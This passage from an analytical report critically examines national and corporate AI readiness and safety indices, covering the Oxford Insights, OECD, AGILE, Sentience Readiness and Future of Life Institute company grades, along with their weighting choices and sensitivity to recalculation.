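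| Development and Diffusion (25%) | 68.5 | 62.7 | 35.8 | 47.7 |
| Resilience (10%) | 83.3 | 82.9 | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Overall rank | 3 | 9 | 40 | 52 |

Iida and colleagues define Policy Capacity as the ability to design and implement effective AI policies in line with a clear national vision, with resources assigned to it and with international cooperation. A score of 100 would be a remarkable finding about any country if it meant that the government was as capable as it needed to be in all these respects.

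The same few scores recur. Five countries have exactly 92.50, and Germany, Iran and the Philippines all have 84.50. This suggests that assessors checked for a limited number of features and awarded fixed points for each. A score of 100 would then mean only that they found every feature on the list, most of which a government can demonstrate by publishing a document, announcing a budget or joining an international body.

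New Zealand's score fits this reading. Until 2025 it was the only OECD member without an AI strategy. It published one that year and scored 92.00, although a government's ability to carry out policy is unlikely to change that fast. Türkiye scored 77.00, about the same as France, even though it has not fulfilled strategy commitments from several years ago, according to the report's regional chapter. Switzerland scored 39.00, less than half of Iran's score, probably because the Swiss government had published fewer of the things that earn points. It is unlikely to be that much worse at making policy.

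The pillar still has some value. A government that has written down its aims and funded them is probably ahead of one that has done neither, and the 18 countries that scored zero have an obvious place to start. But the pillar's name suggests that it measures ability, when the evidence is mostly about commitments.

Public Sector Adoption raises a similar problem. France scored 97.18, third-highest in the world, but came last of the ten countries in the ITIF survey of public servants mentioned earlier. ITIF warns that government strategies do not automatically affect practice. The News International's *Which countries are worst and best in public sector AI race?* reports that nearly 45% of French public servants said they never used AI at work, and 74% said it could not do any part of their job. Saudi Arabia came first, with about two-thirds reporting that they used AI tools daily, according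 to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption*.

Both results could be accurate. The Oxford Insights pillar covers whether a government's digital policy encourages trials of AI and whether the government can deliver services online, and France may do both well while most of its officials work as they did before. The survey also has weaknesses, since people may misreport what they do and Google, which sells AI tools, sponsored it. Still, someone who saw only the score of 97.18 would probably assume that AI use is common in the French civil service. 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan ranks 119th in AI Readiness Index, lagging behind neighbors* notes that the index doesn't measure how many people use ChatGPT or similar tools.

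Incomplete records can make a country look less capable than it is. China scored 49.02 for Public Sector Adoption, well below Bhutan's 73.11. Iida and colleagues warn that China's eighth place probably understates its capabilities, because its government discloses little about its AI projects, outsiders have limited access to data on where it uses AI, and Chinese companies work largely apart from Western platforms.

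The Resilience pillar is the most relevant to safety preparedness. Denmark leads it with 90.01, and the United States, home to many of the companies building the most advanced AI, is ninth with 78.28. Kenya is 18th, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands. Membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study risks from advanced AI, seems to raise a country's score. Kenya is the only member in sub-Saharan Africa, and the report attributes the Pacific region's relatively good result to Australia and New Zealand having joined and set up their own institutes. A safety institute is much more relevant to preparedness than a broadband connection, but a country would apparently also earn credit for an institute with five employees and no right to see a company's models.

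Resilience also has little effect on the overall ranking. Under the inferred weights, a country with zero for Resilience and full marks on everything else would score 90 and rank above the United States.

### Progress on agreed recommendations

The OECD.AI Index takes nearly the opposite approach to the IMF's. Its 28 indicators are specific to AI, according to its technical paper (OECD, 2026). This limits the countries it can cover. The IMF can include data on fixed telephone lines for almost any country, whereas the OECD covers only its own members and plans to add others as comparable data become available.

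The index has a narrower purpose than the word "readiness" suggests. In 2019 OECD governments adopted ten principles for trustworthy AI, which they updated in 2024. Five of these are recommendations to governments, and each has its own component in the index: investing in AI research and development, fostering an inclusive environment for AI, shaping policy and governance that can work across borders, building skills and preparing for changes in the labour market, and cooperating internationally. The other five principles, including one on the robustness, security and safety of AI systems, have no component of their own.

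Anyone who builds a readiness index has to decide what governments ought to be doing, and critics can always object to the choice. This index's standard is easier to defend than most because it measures how far OECD members have followed recommendations they already agreed to. However, the index omits anything the recommendations omit. If they don't ask governments to rehearse for an AI emergency, a country can score well without having done so.

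The index took two years to develop. An expert group met eight times, and the OECD presented the method and results five times to its working party on AI governance, which includes delegates from member governments. This consultation makes governments more likely to accept the results, and people who work on national AI policy know things about the data that OECD statisticians may not. It also gave the governments being scored a say in how the OECD calculates the scores, which is a reason to welcome outside checks.

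The technical paper describes how the OECD filled gaps in the data, normalised the indicators, and weighted and combined them. According to National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the paper, it also includes results for 2023 and 2024 and tests of robustness and sensitivity, and scores differ greatly between countries and between components. Because scores differ between components, it is useful to look at the components separately. A country that invests heavily in research may have done little to retrain its workers.

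The OECD says the index is not meant to rank countries and does not measure overall AI readiness or digital maturity. The scores also do not show in absolute terms how much of the recommendations a country has carried out. The OECD updates the index every year and advises caution in comparing years, because the indicators and data may change. Readers can still rank countries by total score, and newspapers usually do. The OECD could discourage this by publishing only the five component scores.

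### Activity and the weights users choose

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures AI activity in each country. Fattorini and colleagues use 42 indicators in eight pillars, including research, the economy, education and responsible AI, to compare 36 countries. Their ranking for 2023 puts the United States first by a wide margin, with China second and the United Kingdom third. Smaller countries such as Singapore look much stronger on per capita figures. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* reports that the 2026 version of the tool also covers 36 countries.

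National totals are more useful for judging which country is likely to build the next powerful system, because the money and computing power needed to train one don't depend on population. Figures per head are a better guide to how far AI has become part of ordinary working life.

The published ranking uses weights from a panel of experts, which users can replace with their own. If all eight pillars have an importance rating of 5, each makes up an eighth of the total. Raising one pillar's rating to 10 increases its weight to 22% and reduces each of the others to 11%. Three ready-made sub-indices cover innovation; economic competitiveness; and policy, governance and public engagement.

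Adjustable weights improve on a fixed formula because they show that the ranking depends on someone's priorities and let a sceptical reader find out how much. They can't improve the data, though. A user who cares most about safety and raises the weight on responsible AI to 10 will depend heavily on the patchy figures that led the experts to give it less weight.

Vibrancy is also hard to treat as any kind of readiness, because more AI companies, investment and research give a government more to oversee. They may also bring it experts and tax revenue, which help with oversight. But a country that doubled its AI industry and kept the same number of inspectors would rise in the ranking while becoming less able to check what the industry was doing.

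### What the records can establish

Statistics and policy records are most useful for showing that something is missing. Haiti scores 17.97 for AI Infrastructure in the Oxford Insights index, so it is safe to conclude that its ministries could not run AI systems on a large scale. Policy documents can be just as informative about safety. By reading national AI strategies, Iida and colleagues found that 13 countries in sub-Saharan Africa promise to monitor risks, but only four include a detailed method for assessing them. A government that hasn't worked out how to assess a risk is unlikely to be good at it.

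The presence of a method, a law or an institute is weaker evidence of readiness. Two countries could have the same AI law, safety institutes of the same size, and identical values on every indicator in the four indices. Yet the staff of one institute may have practised responding to an incident and know whom to call at the AI companies, while the staff of the other only write reports.

Indicators that record whether a country has an AI strategy or law will also become less useful for telling prepared countries from unprepared ones as more governments adopt such policies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more than half of newly adopted national AI strategies came from developing countries that had not had one before.

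None of the four indices ties its score to a level of AI capability, which makes far more capable AI a harder problem for them. A rule that requires companies to report an incident within two weeks may be adequate while AI systems mostly answer questions, but it would be useless against a system that could do serious damage in an afternoon. The rule would earn the same points in both cases. The Stanford HAI report's co-chairs write that the field is growing faster than the systems around it can adapt, and an index that records only whether institutions exist can't show how far they have fallen behind.

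The records can also understate readiness, and this may matter most for security. A government agency that has learned to detect a dangerous model, or to shut down a data centre within an hour, has good reasons to keep that secret, so an index compiled from published sources would leave the ability out of its country's score.

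## Scores given by experts and language models

The indices that come closest to measuring readiness for advanced AI all depend on judgement, whether they score countries or the companies that build the most capable models. No statistical office records, for example, whether a government has a plan in case people lose control of an AI system, so someone has to read what governments and companies have published and score it.

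Judgement lets index makers assess things that the IMF can't measure by counting telephone lines and graduates. For instance, someone who reads a company's safety policy can notice that its safety committee has no power to stop a release. But the score then depends on who reads the policy and how much the company chose to reveal.

### A safety index for 40 countries

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, February 2025) comes closest to scoring countries on safety preparedness. It has six pillars. Yi Zeng, who leads the team, runs several research centres in Beijing, and Chinese public funds paid for the work.

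| Pillar | What raises a country's score |
|---|---|
| Governance environment | Good cybersecurity and few recorded AI incidents |
| National institutions | An AI safety institute, network or laboratory |
| Governance instruments | Laws on AI safety, and technical or policy frameworks |
| Research status | Papers and patents on AI safety |
| International participation | Involvement in up to ten declarations, commitments and dialogues |
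| Existential safety | Government and company plans for existential risks from AI |

The United States comes first with 76.0 out of 100, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6, China with 72.7 and South Korea with 70.3. The scores fall steadily to 40.2 for the Netherlands in twelfth place, then drop 12 points to Argentina in thirteenth. Peru is last with 15.8.

The results depend heavily on what the team counted as AI safety. Its list of national safety institutions includes Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, citing a government announcement about new tools against cybercrime. The unit's job is to use AI against crime, not to test AI models for danger. The mix-up is understandable, since the Spanish *seguridad* and the Chinese *anquan* can each mean safety or security.

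The same ambiguity affects the laws. Zeng and colleagues found AI safety laws or frameworks in 17 of the 40 countries, and both kinds in nine. They acknowledge that most of the laws are about cybersecurity and information security. The American entry is a Senate bill from 2015, and the Canadian one is a cybersecurity bill that never became law. Good cybersecurity law can help a country stop thieves from stealing a powerful model, but it is weak evidence that anyone could stop a company from releasing a model that it shouldn't.

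The incident count is also hard to interpret. Countries lose points for having more AI incidents in the OECD's incident monitor, but a low count may only mean that a country hardly uses AI or that nobody reports incidents there. Research is easier to measure. The team used keywords and a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to identify AI safety papers, and found that China produced 28.8% of them and the United States 28.1%. Singapore had the highest share of safety papers within its own AI research, at 9.1%. These figures indicate where a government could look for experts but don't measure whether it has hired any.

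### How the existential safety pillar works

The sixth pillar is the only part of any national index discussed so far that explicitly covers existential risks, which are those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The government's strategy for such risks makes up 60% of the pillar, and the plans of the country's AI companies make up the other 40%.

For the government part, the team found no strategy in any of the 40 countries. For the company part, it took grades from the 2024 edition of an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Only three countries had a graded company. The United States had four, and the highest grade among them was Anthropic's D+. The United Kingdom had Google DeepMind with a D, and China had Zhipu AI with an F.

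If a D is worth a quarter of full marks, as on the usual American four-point scale, the United Kingdom gets 10 out of 100 for existential safety (0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 25), but its total is 74.6. The report doesn't state the weights of the pillars, but if they count equally, the other five must average about 87. With equal weights, the compensability problem noted earlier means that a country with a zero on existential safety could still score 83, even though the index has "safety" in its title.

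Using company grades for countries also has odd effects. Switzerland has no company in the table, so it presumably gets nothing for this part of the pillar, the same as a country whose leading company got an F. A country whose companies build dangerous systems and have a poor plan for them would score higher than both. A company's nationality isn't always clear either. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American firm. It counts as British here, but the pillar on international participation gives the United Kingdom no credit for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed.

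The finding that no government has a strategy is probably the index's most important, and it is also the hardest to check. Zeng and colleagues don't say what a government would have had to publish to earn points. A more lenient scorer might have given some credit to countries that had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. The team counted both under other pillars, which is reasonable because a country can test models for years without deciding what to do if one turns out to be uncontrollable.

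### The AGILE Index

The safety index takes its framework from a broader project by the same team. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, up from 14 countries and 39 indicators in the first edition. Its four pillars are a country's level of AI development, its governance environment, its governance instruments and the effectiveness of its governance. China ranks first and the United States second, the reverse of their order in the previous edition.

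The project's guiding principle is that governance should keep pace with development. The total score doesn't measure whether it does, because it adds the two together. Suppose one country scores 90 for development and 50 on each of the other pillars, while another scores 30 for development and 60 on the rest. The first gets 60 overall and the second 52.5, although the second has more governance relative to its AI development. The team compares the two elsewhere in the report, where it sorts countries into types and describes Ireland, Israel and New Zealand as places where governance lags behind development.

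Some indicators would look strange in a safety index. The effectiveness pillar includes school mathematics scores, women's use of the internet and firms' willingness to adopt AI. It also gives points when people trust AI companies to protect their data and expect AI to improve their lives. Such trust might result from good governance, or it might mean that people have not yet heard much about the risks. According to the report, awareness, trust and optimism about AI tend to be higher in poorer countries.

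The rules for scoring laws are clear enough that anyone who disagrees with a score can check it against the law and dispute it. A country gets 100 points for a comprehensive national AI law in force, 50 for one that it has drafted or has passed but not yet brought into effect, and 0 if it has neither. A country that plans to legislate but has not published a draft also gets 0.

Even so, the rules have not produced one clear score for the United States. Zeng and colleagues say that it lost first place mainly because its more lenient approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of a 2023 executive order on safe AI, reduced its score for AI law. But their methodology still uses the United States as its example of a country that gets the full 100 points, perhaps because nobody updated the example. A drop from 100 to 50 on this indicator would lower the overall score by only about 0.6 points,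 since the indicator is one of three in its dimension, the dimension one of seven in its pillar, and the pillar one of four. If that was the main reason the United States lost first place, its score and China's must have been almost equal.

Neither the AGILE Index nor the safety index seems to have had a 2026 edition. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, by a separate Chinese team, came out in July 2026. It ranks the United States first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

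### A language model as the scorer

In *The Sentience Readiness Index*, Tony Rost takes no position on whether AI systems will ever be able to feel pleasure or suffer. He runs the Harder Problem Project, which publishes the index, and argues that building the relevant institutions early is a small burden compared with needing them and not having them.

Hardly any statistics exist on how prepared countries are for sentient AI, so Rost used language models for the first round of scoring. He started with a rubric that divided six categories into smaller items. Policy environment, for example, has four items worth up to 25 points each, including how open regulators are and whether the law's definitions are flexible enough to cover new kinds of minds. Research environment has two, researchers' freedom and their capacity, worth up to 50 points each.

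In the next stage, Rost gave the models the rubric and some context about each jurisdiction, and asked them for scores. He ran this several times to see how stable the results were. The organisation's scientific advisers and outside consultants then read the scores and the models' reasons, looking for errors and systematic bias. They revised the scores and repeated the process until the results were stable.

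The index covers 30 countries and the European Union. This is how the categories turned out:

| Category | Weight | Average score | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy environment | 20% | 38 | 55 |
| Institutional engagement | 15% | 20 | 35 |
| Research environment | 15% | 50 | 70 |
| Professional readiness | 20% | 17 | 20 |
| Public discourse | 15% | 24 | 40 |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% | 50 | 75 |

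The United Kingdom leads with 49 out of 100, ahead of the European Union with 46.75 and the United States with 45.25. The average is 33, and Turkey is last with 14.25. No jurisdiction reaches 60, the score at which Rost calls one "moderately prepared". He attributes the British result partly to a 2022 law that recognises animal sentience and set up a permanent committee to examine how government policy affects sentient animals. The committee could in principle also consider AI.

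Research scores exceed professional readiness in all 31 jurisdictions, by 34 points on average. The gap is smallest in Russia, at 15 points, and largest in Japan and Canada, at 52. Scientists have had journals on consciousness for decades, but therapists have little guidance on what to tell the patients they already see who grieve when a company shuts down their AI companion. Rost gives professional readiness one of the two highest weights because doctors, lawyers and journalists would be among those who had to act.

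He goes too far in calling research "universally" the strongest category and professional readiness "universally" the weakest. In his table, research is the highest category in only 12 of the 31 jurisdictions, and professional readiness is the lowest in 20. Germany, for instance, scores higher on professional readiness than on institutional engagement. The gap between research and professional readiness is still the clearest result in the index.

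A rubric about sentience can also reward AI governance in general. Mexico has the highest policy score, 62, because its legislators have introduced many AI bills and proposed a constitutional amendment on AI regulation. China is among the leaders for institutional engagement because it requires AI ethics committees. Rost acknowledges that these committees deal with security, competitiveness and social stability, and that the score reflects institutions that could be redirected towards sentience. This is a generous reading of engagement, and it would give points to almost any country with a large AI bureaucracy.

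### How far to trust the language model's scores

Rost cites two studies in support of the method. Zheng and colleagues found that strong language models agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, and Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT annotated texts better than trained crowd-workers. Both results are relevant, but the tasks were easier in an important way, because the models were given the material they judged.

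Scoring the professions in Thailand requires information about what Thai doctors' and lawyers' associations have been doing, and much of the evidence will be in Thai. If a model's training data contains little about them, the model may well give a low score, which readers can't distinguish from a low score for a profession that has done nothing. Rost acknowledges that training data can be out of date and cover some regions better than others. Some of the low scores outside North America and Europe may come from these gaps in the data.

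Language models have advantages as scorers because they can apply the same rubric consistently to 31 jurisdictions, and anyone can run them again. A jurisdiction's score typically varied by about four points between runs, which is more than the United Kingdom's lead over the European Union. Repetition can't reveal an error shared by every run, however, and a model that makes an error about India will probably repeat it each time.

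The human reviewers saw the model's scores before they judged the countries themselves, and people who have just seen a number tend to stay close to it. The usual safeguard is to have several people score the same cases independently and then calculate how well they agree. Nobody had done this for the index when it came out. Rost plans to do it for the next edition, along with a formal process for reaching consensus among experts.

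Until then, the broad result is easier to believe than the individual scores. Only a very large error could give a well-prepared country 17 points for professional readiness, and it is plausible anyway that most professional bodies have not thought about sentient AI. The index puts Spain 0.2 points ahead of Switzerland, but that gap is too small to show which country is better prepared.

### Grading the companies

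The companies that build the most capable AI are in some ways better suited to expert judgement than countries, because there are only a few of them and they publish long documents about their safety work. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine of them on 37 indicators. This fourth edition, from July 2026, covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collect the evidence from company documents, research papers, test results and the press. They also send each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered this time.

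Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade for each domain they know about. The panel includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager and Yi Zeng, whose own safety index used the institute's grades from 2024. The experts decide how much each indicator matters within a domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A- and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the total.

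The table compares the results with the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from December 2025.

| Company | Total, December 2025 | Total, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
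| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F |

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score fell by only 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. All the published totals are consistent with rounding down to the nearest grade, although the Future of Life Institute's report calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+ at one point. Under the same rule, a company can get an F even if most experts gave it a D. Two Ds and an F average 0.67, which rounds down to an F.

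Changes between editions are hard to interpret for other reasons too. The institute added two indicators in 2026, on major safety incidents and on military use, and Trager was new to the panel. DeepSeek's score fell by more than half in seven months, but this may be because the experts had come to expect more, not because the company had become less careful.

### The grades for existential safety

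Existential safety is the weakest domain across the industry. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its controls on models it uses internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. In December the three leading companies all had a D. Anthropic and OpenAI have since risen to D+, and the other companies graded in both editions have kept the same grades.

Even the D+ may overstate the quality of the three leaders' plans. The panel found that none of them had an explicit safety strategy, and that they did better than the rest because of their research and their help for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". A company can therefore earn most of its credit in this domain for research, which is necessary, without saying what it will do if that research fails.

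The reviewers also questioned the research. One argued that interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model, can't be the main safety strategy, because noticing a danger doesn't prevent it. Another doubted that a model's written reasoning reveals how it reached a decision. Many safety researchers would be more optimistic about both methods, so a different panel could have given a C based on the same evidence.

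Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the total, so Anthropic could fall to an F in this domain and still keep its C+ overall. The domain grade, rather than the total, is therefore the relevant score for judging whether a company could control a far more capable system.

The reviewers' comments are often more informative than the grades. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it, and no other company disclosed anything about this. None of the nine companies has run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people do serious harm. Facts like these are directly relevant to whether a company could prevent a disaster, and no national index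 in use would capture them.

### Objections to the grades

Mistral, which came last, says that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it argues that its customers can add the safety controls that suit them. It adds that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models limit those companies' power.

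The objection is partly right. One indicator assesses whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights. But Mistral also hasn't published a safety framework or answered the survey, and it could have done both while keeping its models open. Z.ai releases open models too, and it scored 0.88 to Mistral's 0.33. The institute doesn't seem to have replied to Mistral publicly. Its report recommends that Mistral publish a framework and engage seriously with existential risk, and neither would require it to stop releasing weights.

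The panel and Anthropic disagree about the company's decision in February 2026 to weaken a safety commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down. One reviewer replied that Anthropic's retreat had weakened safety frameworks throughout the industry. The report adds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their commitments, and that promises which depend on competitors' behaviour encourage a race to the bottom.

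Who is right depends largely on what would happen after one company paused, which nobody has tested. The pause might achieve little if rivals carried on and overtook the company, but it might achieve a lot if it embarrassed them or prompted governments to act. When the panel lowers a grade for a weaker promise, it takes a side in this argument, and a reader who agrees with Anthropic could fairly raise the grade again.

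Axios also notes that several panel members have strong concerns about advanced AI, as does the Future of Life Institute. David Krueger, one of the seven, calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on the institute's website. The institute says it chose the panel for expertise and the absence of conflicts of interest, and accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. A severe panel probably lowers the grades more than it changes the ranking. More optimistic experts might have given Anthropic a B, but they would be very unlikely to rank Mistral above it.

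The indicators also reflect the institute's own views. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey and another for endorsing an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company might decline to sign because it disagrees with a ban, which is unrelated to how openly it shares information.

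### A checklist for company promises

SaferAI, a French non-profit, applies a more detailed method to a narrower subject. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention it and 100% if the company handles it in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

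Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only 51%, a shortfall that min-max scaling would have hidden.

SaferAI updated these ratings in July 2026, but the older ones still show how much the level of a score depends on the scale. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence for its safety frameworks domain, but leaves the grading to its own panel, which gave Anthropic a B-. That is 2.7 out of 4.3, or 63%, compared with 34% from SaferAI. Anthropic changed its framework between the two assessments, but the reviewers did not approve of all the changes, so the difference probably reflects the scorers more than the company. Both organisations put Anthropic first, but because they share criteria, their agreement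 is not strong independent confirmation of that ranking.

### Secrecy and disagreement

Experts can only judge what they can see. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices private. It also can't verify what companies say about themselves. It left out security measures against the theft of model weights because companies rarely disclose them. This omission is serious because a thief who gets the weights can remove every safeguard the panel graded. The institute also warns that safety culture is hard to document and may count for too little in the scores.

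Publishing more can therefore raise a grade even if nothing else changes. xAI answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but not for this one, and its overall grade fell from D to F. Reviewers had many other complaints about xAI, such as reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors, so the missing survey explains at most part of the drop, and outsiders can't tell how much.

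Agreement between scorers matters just as much, but the simplest measure of it, the percentage of cases on which they agree, can mislead. Suppose two experts each decide whether ten governments have an adequate plan for AI emergencies, and they agree on eight. If each expert says yes 80% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 68% of cases by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that Rost plans to use, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 80% agreement that Rost cites for language models needs the same correction before it is good evidence of their reliability.

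Nobody outside the institute can do this calculation for the company grades, because the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential. Confidentiality lets experts be frank about companies that may fund their field or employ their students. It also prevents readers from knowing whether a C came from seven experts who all gave a C or from a panel split between As and Fs. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

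The panel is small, and not every expert grades every domain, so one expert can change a company's overall grade. If five experts grade a domain and one raises a company's grade by a full letter, the company's total rises by about 0.03, which would have been enough to return OpenAI to a C+.

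## What recalculation does to scores and ranks

Index makers choose weights, a formula and a way of scoring the evidence, and others could reasonably choose differently. Sensitivity analysis means recalculating an index with other choices to see how far the scores and ranks move. In AI indices, the countries at the very top usually stay there, while some in the middle can move by 20 or 30 places.

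### Small changes to the weights

In *The Sentience Readiness Index*, Rost moved the weights of the two heaviest categories up or down by five percentage points. He reports rank correlations above 0.99 with the original order, where 1 means that two rankings are identical. With equal weights for all six categories, the correlation was 0.995 and one jurisdiction changed tier. (The index sorts scores into five tiers, such as "minimally prepared" for 20 to 39 and "partially prepared" for 40 to 59.)

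One country can move a long way in the ranking even when the correlation is 0.99. Rost uses Spearman's correlation, which is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of countries, d is how many places each one moves, and Σ is the sum over all countries. Suppose one of 195 countries falls from 1st to 111th and the 110 countries it passes each move up one place. The squares add up to 12,210, and the correlation is still 0.99. Among Rost's 31 jurisdictions, one could fall at most six places in the same way without taking the correlation below 0.99. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore much weaker evidence in a large index that no country has moved far.

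The result also depends on how far the test moves the weights. When Rost gave research and adaptive capacity 30% each and the other categories 10% each, ten jurisdictions changed tier, although the rank correlation was still 0.957. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which scores industries, tested a much narrower range. It used 10,000 random sets of weights, all within five points of the original ones, and five reference industries moved by an average of 0.19 places. This shows that small errors in the weights have little effect, but critics often want to change an index's weights by far more than five points. The IMF's principal components check was similarly limited, because it left the four dimensions at 25% each.

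The pillar scores that Iida and colleagues publish for the Oxford Insights index allow a bigger change. If all six pillars had equal weights instead of the weights inferred earlier, the United States, France and the United Kingdom would keep the top three places, but China would fall from 8th to 12th and Denmark would rise from 11th to 5th. China ranks second in the world on both AI Infrastructure and Development and Diffusion, and the combined weight of these two pillars would drop from half to a third. Denmark ranks first on Resilience, the pillar closest to safety preparedness, and the weight of that pillar would rise from 10% to 17%.

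### Drawing the weights at random

Testing a few alternative sets of weights leaves out most of those that someone might defend. A more thorough method is to draw thousands of sets at random, rank the countries with each, and count how often each country takes each place.

In the earlier example, countries A, B and C had goalpost scores for safety staff and incident plans. If the weight on staff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, C comes first 56% of the time and last the other 44%. A does the reverse, and B is always second.

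*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the 2023 edition of Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries on seven criteria. Tortoise gave research 26% of the weight, commercial ventures 24% and government strategy only 4%. The team drew random weights in two rounds, first without restrictions and then keeping Tortoise's order of importance. They ranked one country above another if it scored higher in more than half of the draws.

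| Country | Tortoise's rank | Any weights | Weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | Below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The top three places look secure, but South Korea could be anywhere from fourth to ninth. Canada and South Korea were so close in the original index that moving one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure made them swap places.

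Random weights aren't neutral, though. Without restrictions, each criterion gets a seventh of the weight on average, so government strategy counts as much as research. The United Kingdom's fall to seventh shows that its fourth place depended on Tortoise's priorities, which may have been good ones. But Tortoise based its weights partly on how complete the data were, which has little to do with how much a criterion matters.

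Campello and colleagues recommend their own rankings as more robust because these stay closer to the rankings that other weights produce. But the team built its rankings from those same random draws, so this result was almost guaranteed. The probabilities of each rank are more useful, because someone who learns that a country has, say, a 30% chance of being fourth and a 25% chance of being sixth will not make much of its exact place.

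The team also found that research had a correlation of about 0.85 with both development and commercial ventures, so giving research the largest weight partly rewards the same strength several times. When they kept Tortoise's weights but used their preferred method to discount overlap, Canada and South Korea swapped places, as did Israel and Germany.

### Changing the formula

Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean usually has a larger effect than adjusting the weights. For the Sentience Readiness Index, Rost found a rank correlation of 0.982 between the two versions and an average move of 1.13 places. Italy fell furthest, from 24th to 29th. He attributes the drop to its score of 5 for professional readiness against 55 for research, but his table gives 10 and 40. In the table, Italy's scores of 5 are for institutional engagement and public discourse. Recalculating from the table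 still puts Italy 29th.

Rank correlations can't detect a change that lowers every score. Applying the geometric mean to the same table lowers the United Kingdom's score from 49 to about 43 and moves about eight jurisdictions down a tier, including France, Canada and Australia. Only five would still count as partially prepared. These drops matter more than Italy's five-place change in rank to anyone who wants to know whether countries are prepared, and not just which is ahead.

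The most extensive test comes from the *Global Index on Responsible AI*. An audit produced 47 alternative rankings of 135 countries. It combined seven ways of normalising the data with three sets of weights and two kinds of mean, and added five methods based on ranks or pairwise comparisons. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, the geometric mean changed the ranks most, especially with equal weights, because many countries have zeros on the survey indicators.

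The range published for each country leaves this out. It comes from 15 versions that all use the arithmetic mean, and it omits the country's best and worst ranks. The published ranges therefore understate the true uncertainty.

| Country | Published rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
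| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 |

Norway ranks first and South Sudan last whichever method is used. But about a third of countries moved by more than ten places, even when the geometric mean is left out. China's published rank is close to the best it gets under any version, and South Africa's is close to its worst. The two countries' ranges overlap, although their published ranks are 35 places apart.

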